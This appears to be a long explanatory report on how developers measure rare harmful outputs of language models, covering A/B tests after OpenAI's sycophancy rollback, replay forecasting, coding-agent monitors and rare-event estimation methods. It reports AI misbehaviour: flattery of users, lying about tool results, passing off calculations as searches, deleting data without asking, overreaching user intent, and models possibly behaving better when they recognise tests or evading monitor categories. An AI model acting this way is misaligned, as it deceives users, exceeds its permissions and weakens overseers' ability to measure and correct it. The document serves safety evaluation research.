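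OpenAI traced the behaviour to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough, and that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem.

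### Too little data or the wrong metric?

The A/B test failed because it lacked a metric for sycophancy. More users would only have made their preference for HH more certain.

Sycophancy is common enough to measure with little data. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and found agreement and flattery on average in all 30 of its tasks. If an update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 15%, labelling about 700 replies per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. OpenAI used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests of GPT-5 to estimate that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o.

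The metrics that the test did include were misleading because they rewarded flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by users' ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. Pinterest's surrogate had a similar weakness when used to evaluate filters that relied on the same classifier scores.

If OpenAI had used a sycophancy metric only to compare HH with its predecessor, GG, the A/B test would have shown how much worse HH was but missed the sycophancy already present in GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, the version OpenAI restored. The guardrail therefore also needs a ceiling on the rate of harmful outputs.

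A test on a small group of users could easily have had too little data to detect the gravest consequences, even with the right metric. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases weren't limited to the few days when HH was in use. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages. If a tenth of the replies to those messages were harmful, the rate would be one in 100,000, and a test would need 2.4 million messages per arm to detect a doubling. Measuring sycophancy would have given an earlier warning, because it is far more common than the crises it may contribute to.

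The decision rule was also at fault. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's own account, wrote that the biggest mistake appeared to be letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B metrics look good. Nobody knows how often such a veto would stop a good model. But delaying an update by a few weeks does much less harm than another rollback, and staff can use the time to follow up a vague objection with a proper measurement. In a day or two, they could have labelled a few hundred replies from each version without knowing which was which.

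### Is it acceptable to test an unproven model on the public?

Every A/B test of a new model gives some people an assistant whose harm rate nobody knows. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree to take part, most chatbot users don't know that they are in an experiment. Some will be in crisis, and the harm may be irreversible. Developers also sometimes foresee the harm. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

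The main argument for live tests is that the alternative is often a full launch, which exposes everyone to the new model. If a new model doubles a harm rate of one in 100,000, a test with 1.2 million conversations in the treatment arm causes about 12 extra harmful conversations. A full launch at 800 million conversations a week causes 8,000 extra every week. Staying with the old model also carries risk, since the new one may be safer. Some problems appear only in real use, as OpenAI argues about subtle changes in tone.

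That argument holds only if the developer is willing to launch anyway. It can't justify exposing people to a model that the developer already has good reason to think is more harmful. Medical researchers apply a similar standard, called equipoise, which allows a trial to assign patients at random only while there is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better.

Testing before release can show whether that uncertainty is genuine. OpenAI used replay before releasing GPT-5.5 to estimate that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy if no other safeguards acted. No user had to see those replies. Outside testers can also find faults while the developer can still fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant, with its external biological safeguards switched off, that rarely refused requests for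 help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. When a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, as it could be here, it is not acceptable to allow any live failures in order to estimate their rate.

Screening also lets fewer bad versions reach the public. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer service agent for managing cards, whose developers tried each new version in simulation before testing it on customers. A judge model checked for one failure, unnecessary transfers to human staff. The live metrics were customer satisfaction and the share of customers who didn't need human help. Like OpenAI's metrics in April 2025, these would not reveal a harmful reply that the customer liked.

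A stopping rule limits how many people a bad model can harm. The sequential alarm for a tenfold rise sounds after about three harmful conversations on average, if the team labels every conversation promptly. This makes a live test much easier to defend when the harm is an insult or a wrong fact, but it helps little when the harm is a death, because the rule acts only after harm has occurred.

Asking users for consent is another possible safeguard. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release. But volunteers probably differ from ordinary users, so their harm rate is a poor estimate of the rate among everyone else.

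OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes testing models first in isolated research environments, then in monitored use inside the company, and only then releasing them to the public. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and the company restricted its internal use at first. This order exposes employees to risk before customers, but employees mostly use the model for work, so their use is unlikely to show how it treats a lonely teenager.

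It is better to add minors and people who have shown signs of distress to the experiment last, after the model has passed its guardrails with everyone else, than to exclude them. Excluding them would protect them during the test, but the developer would learn little about the users most at risk, who would get the new model at launch anyway. Once they are included, human reviewers should check their conversations more closely than the statistics alone would require.

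## Can replaying past conversations replace a live test?

Replay shows how a new model would answer real users before any of them has used it. A developer takes past conversations, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the replies that break the policy. Nobody receives those replies, and the model can answer the same message hundreds of times, which isn't possible in a live test. But replay covers only one reply at a time, in conversations people had with an older model. In OpenAI's main test of the method, replay predicted most of the large changes but was off by a factor of 21 on one. It is a good way to choose which models to test live, but a poor substitute for a live test.

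### How replay produces a forecast

Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the opening) and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
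4. Fix the judge's instructions for each category, then record the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on live traffic and compare.

Because the first step picks messages, longer conversations are more likely to be selected, and the result is a rate per reply. The last step makes it possible to check the forecast, which a score on deliberately difficult prompts does not.

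### Sampling each opening many times

In live traffic, each opening gets one reply. In replay, the model can answer it K times, which removes some of the luck from the estimate. Let q be an opening's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply is harmful when it answers once. The harmful output rate p is the average of q over all openings. With N openings and K replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

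(1/N) × {Var(q) + average of q(1 − q) / K}

The first term comes from the random choice of openings. The second comes from randomness in the model's replies, and sampling K replies to each opening divides it by K.

The gain depends on how reliably a risky opening produces harm. Let a be the probability that a second reply to the same opening is also harmful, given that the first one was. For a rare harm, the variance is then about

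(p/N) × {a + (1 − a)/K}

The table shows how many times as many openings a team would need for the same precision with only one reply to each.

| Chance that a second reply is also harmful | 10 replies per opening | 100 replies per opening | Unlimited replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

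Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful and the team has 100,000 openings. It expects to find one harmful reply if it generates one reply to each opening, and 100 if it generates 100 replies to each. If every risky opening produces harm 1% of the time, those 100 harmful replies come from about 60 different openings and give a good estimate. If the figure is 50%, they come from about two openings, and another sample of 100,000 openings might easily contain no risky ones or four.

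Sampling several replies to the same opening makes sense only when a team has fewer openings than replies it can judge. A team that can judge a million replies gets a more precise estimate of the rate from a million openings with one reply each than from 10,000 openings with 100 each. ChatGPT has plenty of openings, and OpenAI's published method generates one reply per opening. Openings are scarcer for a coding agent because the team has to rebuild the files and tools behind every task it replays.

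### Giving two models the same openings

Replay can also give both models the same openings, so neither gets a harder set by chance. This helps only to the extent that the same openings are risky for both models. Pairing the models this way subtracts twice the covariance between their elicitation probabilities from the variance of the difference, and for a rare harm that covariance is small unless the risky openings often produce the harm.

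Suppose an old model has a harm rate of one in 100,000, and all the harm comes from openings where the model fails 10% of the time. The new model fails 20% of the time in the same openings, which doubles the harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level, a test needs the following number of openings per model.

| Replies per opening | Different openings for each model | Same openings for both |
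|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 million | 2.0 million |
| 100 | 410,000 | 98,000 |

With one reply per opening, pairing saves only 13%, because nearly all the noise comes from chance in which replies go wrong. Repeated sampling removes most of that noise, and pairing then removes most of what is left. If the new model fails on entirely different openings from the old one, pairing saves nothing and the right-hand column matches the left.

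Replaying the 98,000 openings would require generating and judging about 20 million replies, four times as many as a live test would produce. Only about ten of the openings would be risky, so the normal approximation behind the 98,000 figure is rough. Even so, a replay on this scale could test for a doubling, which would otherwise require 2.4 million live conversations with an unproven model.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

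Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misconduct, such as lying about a tool's output. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release. They then improved the replay environment and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

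A selection of the results, per 100,000 replies, shows how uneven they were.

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

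Replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the assistant passes off browser calculations as searches, was 21 times too low. The rate more than tripled, while replay had forecast a fall to less than a sixth of the old rate.

Across all 20 categories and three launches, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the categories' rates range from about one to several hundred in 100,000, any method that can tell common faults from rare ones will achieve a high correlation. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's live rates, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

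The study's main registered test compared replay with this assumption that nothing changes. It scored each forecast by how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were right. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and the one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that replay improves on the old rate. (The p-value had been 0.20 until the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a worse guide than it was.)

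This result is little help in judging replay on rare harms, though, because the score gives most weight to categories with many events. Three of those categories largely decided the result. Replay did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Over the other 17 categories, the two methods scored almost the same.

Replay looks better when rates change a lot. Where a category's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's forecast for GPT-5.4 was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in eight of 11 cases, compared with three of nine where the rate had changed less. But a developer can't know beforehand which categories will change, and the comparison favours replay by design, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category with a large change.

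A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which it already used for launch decisions. For content harms whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one launch with frozen forecasts, and replay got all four right. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties on extremism, where neither model had failed any prompts. For smaller changes, replay was right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine, so neither did much better than chance.

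All these comparisons check one judged rate against another. If the judge wrongly flags 30 harmless replies in 100,000 under every model, those false flags appear in both the forecast and the outcome, so the two rates will agree more closely than the true rates of harm do. A good forecast therefore doesn't show that the judge is right. Replay can also add false flags. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the stored conversations made the judge wrongly flag replies for fabricated facts, possibly more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

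### Looking for faults that nobody has listed

The third step of replay is to search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Its one success involved calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before the release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

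Researchers searched live conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new faults. To bound the rate of any fault they missed, they assumed that the search always finds a fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A fault with a true rate of 2.86 in 100,000 would occur 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there are up to ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

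The bound depends on the assumption of perfect recall, and a single fairly common fault is weak evidence for that. A related test on OpenAI's monitor for coding agents was less encouraging. The company removed each known category from the monitor's instructions in turn, to imitate a fault that nobody had thought of. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases a severity of at least 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but it gave fewer than half of them the 3 normally needed for human review.

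### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Any difference between the rate in that replay and GPT-5.4's live rate comes from the environment, while any difference between that replay and the one using GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in what people talk about.

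The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounted for at least a factor of eight in the calculator hacking miss. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service, a problem it has since fixed.

A developer can measure this error before release by replaying past conversations with the old model and comparing the result with that model's live rate. For harassment, the replay of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, while its live rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual live rate of 63.4. But the adjustment isn't reliable, because it makes the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse.

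The dates of the replayed conversations also matter, because misbehaviour rates drift while a single model is in service, although the largest changes came between models. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on January 31, about six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. Williams and colleagues chose a long window for its breadth, but later concluded that the most recent traffic would probably have been a better guide.

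Chance also makes forecasts for the rarest harms imprecise. A forecast of 5.5 in 100,000 from 200,000 replayed conversations would be based on only 11 harmful replies, and its exact 95% interval would run from 2.7 to 9.8 in 100,000. GPT-5.4's live rates for self-harm, extremism and mental health were all between 3 and 6 in 100,000, so moderate forecast errors in those categories may be due to chance.

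### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three recent models. The resulting forecasts of fault rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would have the lower rate of a given fault.

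Some forecasts had much larger errors than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll, who extended the test to five models, report that 95% of the forecasts based on WildChat fell within a factor of 11 of the live rate. Forecasts that accurate can distinguish a fault that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but they are far too imprecise for a launch rule that forbids the rate from doubling.

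The forecasts were worst for six categories that involve tools or long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few such tasks. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses to identify deception. Without it, the average error for misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was concentrated in concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, as one would expect when the uncertainty appears in the reasoning but is left out of the answer.

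Anyone can replay public conversations with any company's model, which is a clear advantage. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 conversation openings from WildChat to 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Petri targets grave misconduct and WildChat is mostly everyday chat, so the agreement may mean that both rankings mainly reflect common faults. A sample of 10,000 is too small to reveal much about rare ones. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the judges could still have favoured OpenAI's models.

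### Coding agents and simulated tools

An agent that edits files and runs commands is harder to replay than a chatbot, because each step depends on what the tools return. Giving an unreleased model real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI instead uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4. At first, when a judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge then chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The team had tuned the simulator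 and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the result shows that this judge couldn't tell the difference, but a more capable model might still tell them apart.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both the new model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. By the coin-flip test, a split at least that uneven has a probability of about 0.0002 if the models are equally prone to misconduct. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%.

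A live comparison would have required those 73 serious actions, some of them destructive, to happen on real systems, so replay is clearly the better first test here. But it doesn't show whether Astra behaves better than older models. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. When replayed on internal tasks, GPT-5.5 had a serious misconduct rate of 0.01%, and Astra's was 0.063%. These rates aren't comparable because the tasks differed and the monitor has since gained five categories. Only replaying GPT-5.5 on the newer tasks would settle which of the two behaves better.

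### Does the model know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Replay reduces this problem for ordinary chat because it starts from real users' conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own conversations by whether they came from a test. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional test sets. It mostly recognised the test sets by their format, such as exam-style questions.

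The evidence from coding agents is weaker. In the replay of internal tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models that originally did the work. If Astra behaved well only because it detected the simulation, the comparison with Sol would be unfair.

The awareness Astra expressed can't explain much of the gap. It appeared in about 5,200 tasks. At Sol's rate of misconduct, an average set of that size would produce about seven serious flags, but the two models differ by 39. OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only the tasks in which neither model had shown any awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol.

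Neither calculation covers awareness that the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of awareness in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo cautioned that the model could have been less aware or its awareness could have been harder to see. OpenAI prefers the judge that compares real and simulated runs, which classified Astra's simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time. But the judge was Sol, and Astra may detect cues that Sol doesn't. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

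After release, a developer can replay the new model on its own live conversations to check whether it recognises tests without saying so. If the model behaves worse in live use than in a faithful replay of the same openings, it may have recognised the replay. But an imperfect simulation would produce the same gap, so the check works only once the simulation is very good.

### What replay leaves out

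In a replay, the user can't react to the new model's reply. Harm often builds up over many messages, but the earlier replies in a replayed conversation all come from the old model. If the new model would have flattered someone for 20 replies, a replay might show the judge only the 20th, after 19 sensible replies from the old model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, though these may not settle the matter for harms that grow slowly, such as delusions and dependence.

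Replay measures how often the new model replies badly in risky situations, but not whether the model makes those situations more common. Suppose 1% of messages come from people who have grown dependent on the assistant, and one in 1,000 of the replies to them is harmful, for an overall rate of one in 100,000. If a warmer model doubles the share of messages from dependent users, and its replies to them are harmful just as often, the overall rate doubles but the replay estimate stays the same.

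The replay forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 harmful replies per 100,000, but GPT-5.4's live rate was 32.1. People may have become more attached to the new model, or the replay environment may have differed from the live product in a way that affected this category. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Developers can also simulate the user. OpenAI tests its models in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the assistant says. The conversation can therefore deteriorate, but OpenAI deliberately makes the simulated users difficult, so the failure rates don't predict how often the assistant will fail with real users. Nobody has yet published a simulated user that behaves enough like the real population for the failure rate in simulation to apply to deployment.

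Past conversations also leave out new uses. If a release adds a tool for managing bank accounts, no past conversation contains a request to move money with it. A more capable model attracts tasks that people had not bothered to give its predecessor. Even the latest traffic would lack both kinds of request, but a live test on 0.1% of users would start to show them within days.

Replay has the same shortage of rare events as any other sample. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer who replays a million has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversation openings more often and correcting for this with weights, as Pinterest does when it chooses posts to label. This works if the user's message reveals the risk. For failures too rare to appear even then, developers have to extrapolate beyond the sample. OpenAI also excludes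 some traffic from its replay sample, so the results don't cover that traffic.

Replay can't capture everything an A/B test measures. A refusal counts as safe in a replay, whether the user then rephrases the question, gives up or finds a worse answer elsewhere. The estimates for GPT-5.5 also describe the model without its surrounding filters. OpenAI therefore expects less harm in the live product, but only live traffic can show how much gets through the whole system.

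### What recent system cards report

Outsiders might expect to find these forecasts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 included replay estimates for harmful content and deception in ordinary ChatGPT use. It also compared replayed GPT-5.4 results with that model's live rates, and reported that the differences sometimes revealed significant bias.

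Later cards have reported less of this for ordinary chat. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra uses replay only for internal coding tasks and reports harmful content on deliberately difficult prompts instead. The content-safety part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) likewise has a section on difficult prompts but none on representative ones.

The Astra card shows that the model handles hard cases at least as well as its predecessor, but not whether one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000 encourages self-harm. OpenAI has the data to estimate this rate, and its study of GPT-5.4 shows how to publish the estimate as a forecast that live data could prove wrong. If each card included a forecast for every category and the live result for the previous card's forecast, readers could see whether errors as large as the one for calculator hacking have become rarer.

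## Can the probability of an output nobody has seen be estimated?

The probability of an unseen output can be estimated, but only by assuming something about the failures that nobody has seen. A developer can ask a model the same question thousands of times, calculate the probability of any reply it might write, and run altered copies that fail more often. Researchers have used these abilities to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts, to sample from a less safe copy, and to concentrate on replies that are starting to go wrong. They have checked such estimates for harmful text down to rates of about one in 100,000, but have checked estimates near one in a billion only for artificial events, such as the appearance of a particular word.

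### A prompt that has never failed still has a failure rate

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. A prompt's elicitation probability is the sum of these products over every harmful reply, so it has a definite value even if no harmful reply has ever appeared. There are too many possible replies to compute this sum directly. Even GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny model, chooses from 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token replies.

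Testing only one reply per request can miss much of a model's risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set. When the models always chose the most likely next token, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

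Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the problem its first formal statement for language models. Given a distribution D of inputs, a model M and a yes-or-no test C of its output, the task is to estimate

Pr over x drawn from D of [C(M(x)) = 1]

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling to find. In their experiments the model always picked its likeliest next token, so all the chance lay in the prompt. Angell and colleagues instead fix the prompt and study chance in the reply. A harmful output rate involves both kinds of chance.

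### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Much of the risk in deployment often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to elicit a harmful output, and a small test set may contain none of the worst ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set to predict how high they will be for the worst prompts in deployment.

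The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Averages of many draws tend towards a bell curve, and in a similar way the largest of many draws tend towards one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), and assume that high scores follow the shape called Gumbel. In that case,

ln(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

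where a and b are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of q, the line means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts rises tenfold.

Suppose the lowest elicitation probability is one in a million among the riskiest 1% of prompts and one in 10,000 among the riskiest 0.1%. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the forecast assumes that it falls by a third again each time the group becomes ten times smaller.

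| Share of prompts at least this risky | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the whole distribution follows this line, the overall rate of harm is about 1.3 per million replies, and more than 90% of that harm comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000. A developer who measured the elicitation probability of 1,000 prompts perfectly would usually still miss most of the risk.

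Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

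The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses may not matter, because the probabilities were often tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Their most relevant forecast for a harmful output rate is of "aggregate risk", the chance that n prompts with one reply each produce at least one harmful reply. When this chance is small, it is close to n times the rate. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to judge whether a harm will show up after launch, but not whether a new model has doubled the rate.

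Most of these tests also used a stand-in for harm. Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful reply, because a single pass through the model is enough to compute it. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled replies repeatedly and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, although the elicitation probabilities in this test were much higher.

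The method's estimates also depend on which prompts happen to be in the test set. In the example above, the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 random prompts could easily be anywhere from one in 110,000 to one in 120. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of one makes it less variable, but ten is still a small sample. The line also has to hold far beyond the data. The tests extended it by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 prompts to the 800 million conversations that ChatGPT might have in a week would extend it by almost six. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployed ones, which is false when users find new uses for a model or adapt to its refusals.

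### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates the elicitation probability of one prompt by drawing replies from a different model, the proposal, that fails more often. Each harmful reply then counts for less, according to how much likelier the proposal was to write it:

estimate = (1/N) × sum over harmful replies of (probability under the original model / probability under the proposal)

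N is the total number of replies, including harmless ones. The ratio is the reply's weight, which corrects for sampling from the proposal just as the other weights correct for choosing risky conversations to label. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal could produce every harmful reply that the original could.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 tries and the proposal gives one once in ten, because the proposal makes every harmful reply 10,000 times as likely. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001. A thousand replies from the proposal contain about 100 harmful ones, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in 100,000. The standard error is about 9% of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need 11 million replies to be as precise.

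In practice, the reduction in sampling has been far smaller. Angell and colleagues made their proposals by shifting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a direction associated with unsafe replies. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The reduction was similar for sycophancy and made-up facts, and larger where the behaviour was rarer.

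The gap between 11,000 and 20 comes mostly from uneven weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (q²/N) × {(1 − r)/r + D/r}

Here q is the true elicitation probability and r is how often the proposal fails. The first part is large when the proposal rarely fails. D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different harmful replies, and is zero if the proposal makes them all more likely by the same factor, as in the example.

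Keeping D small is difficult because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models differ by only 5% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 17,000 over 200 tokens. When a model reasons at length before answering, the product includes thousands of ratios.

### When the less safe model fails differently

Importance sampling gives badly wrong estimates if the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model has. This could happen if half of the original model's harmful replies are blunt and half are subtle, but the proposal's are much more often blunt.

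| Kind of harmful reply | Original model | Proposal | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.00005 |
| Subtle | 5 in a million | 5 in 100 million | 100 |

A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal will almost always contain about 100 blunt failures and no subtle ones, which gives an estimate of five in a million, half the true rate. About one such sample in 20,000 contains a subtle failure, whose weight of 100 raises the estimate to 10%, 10,000 times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but its variance is 50 times that of ordinary sampling.

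The usual warning sign, a low effective sample size, is also missing. The 100 blunt failures have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 100 and the estimate looks precise. Yang and colleagues point out that failures missing from the sample can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high.

Drawing half of the replies from the original model limits every weight to two, just as random draws limit the weights in labelling. In the example, this reduces the variance to roughly that of ordinary sampling, but no lower, because the proposal does not help with subtle failures. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token, which guarantees only that no reply is impossible. With an equal mixture at each of 100 tokens, the weight could in theory reach 2¹⁰⁰.

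Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal by adjusting the model's weights. The training rewards a signal related to the failure and penalises departures from the original model, with a heavier penalty when the importance weights become uneven. It needs no examples of the failure, so it can be used when nobody has any. A signal that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow. For the event "an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data", rewarding any delete command would waste samples on attempts without permission, but could still lead the model to every route that ends in deletion. If the signal rewarded only one route, samples from the others would have enormous importance weights.

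They tested this on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using events such as a chosen token appearing in the reply. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. For events below one in ten million on GPT-2, estimates from 128 replies were off by a factor of at most about 16 in 95% of runs, averaged over events. However, a target token provides an unusually good signal because the model computes its probability at every step, and there is no comparable signal for an event such as confirming a frightened user's delusion.

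### Splitting replies that start to go wrong

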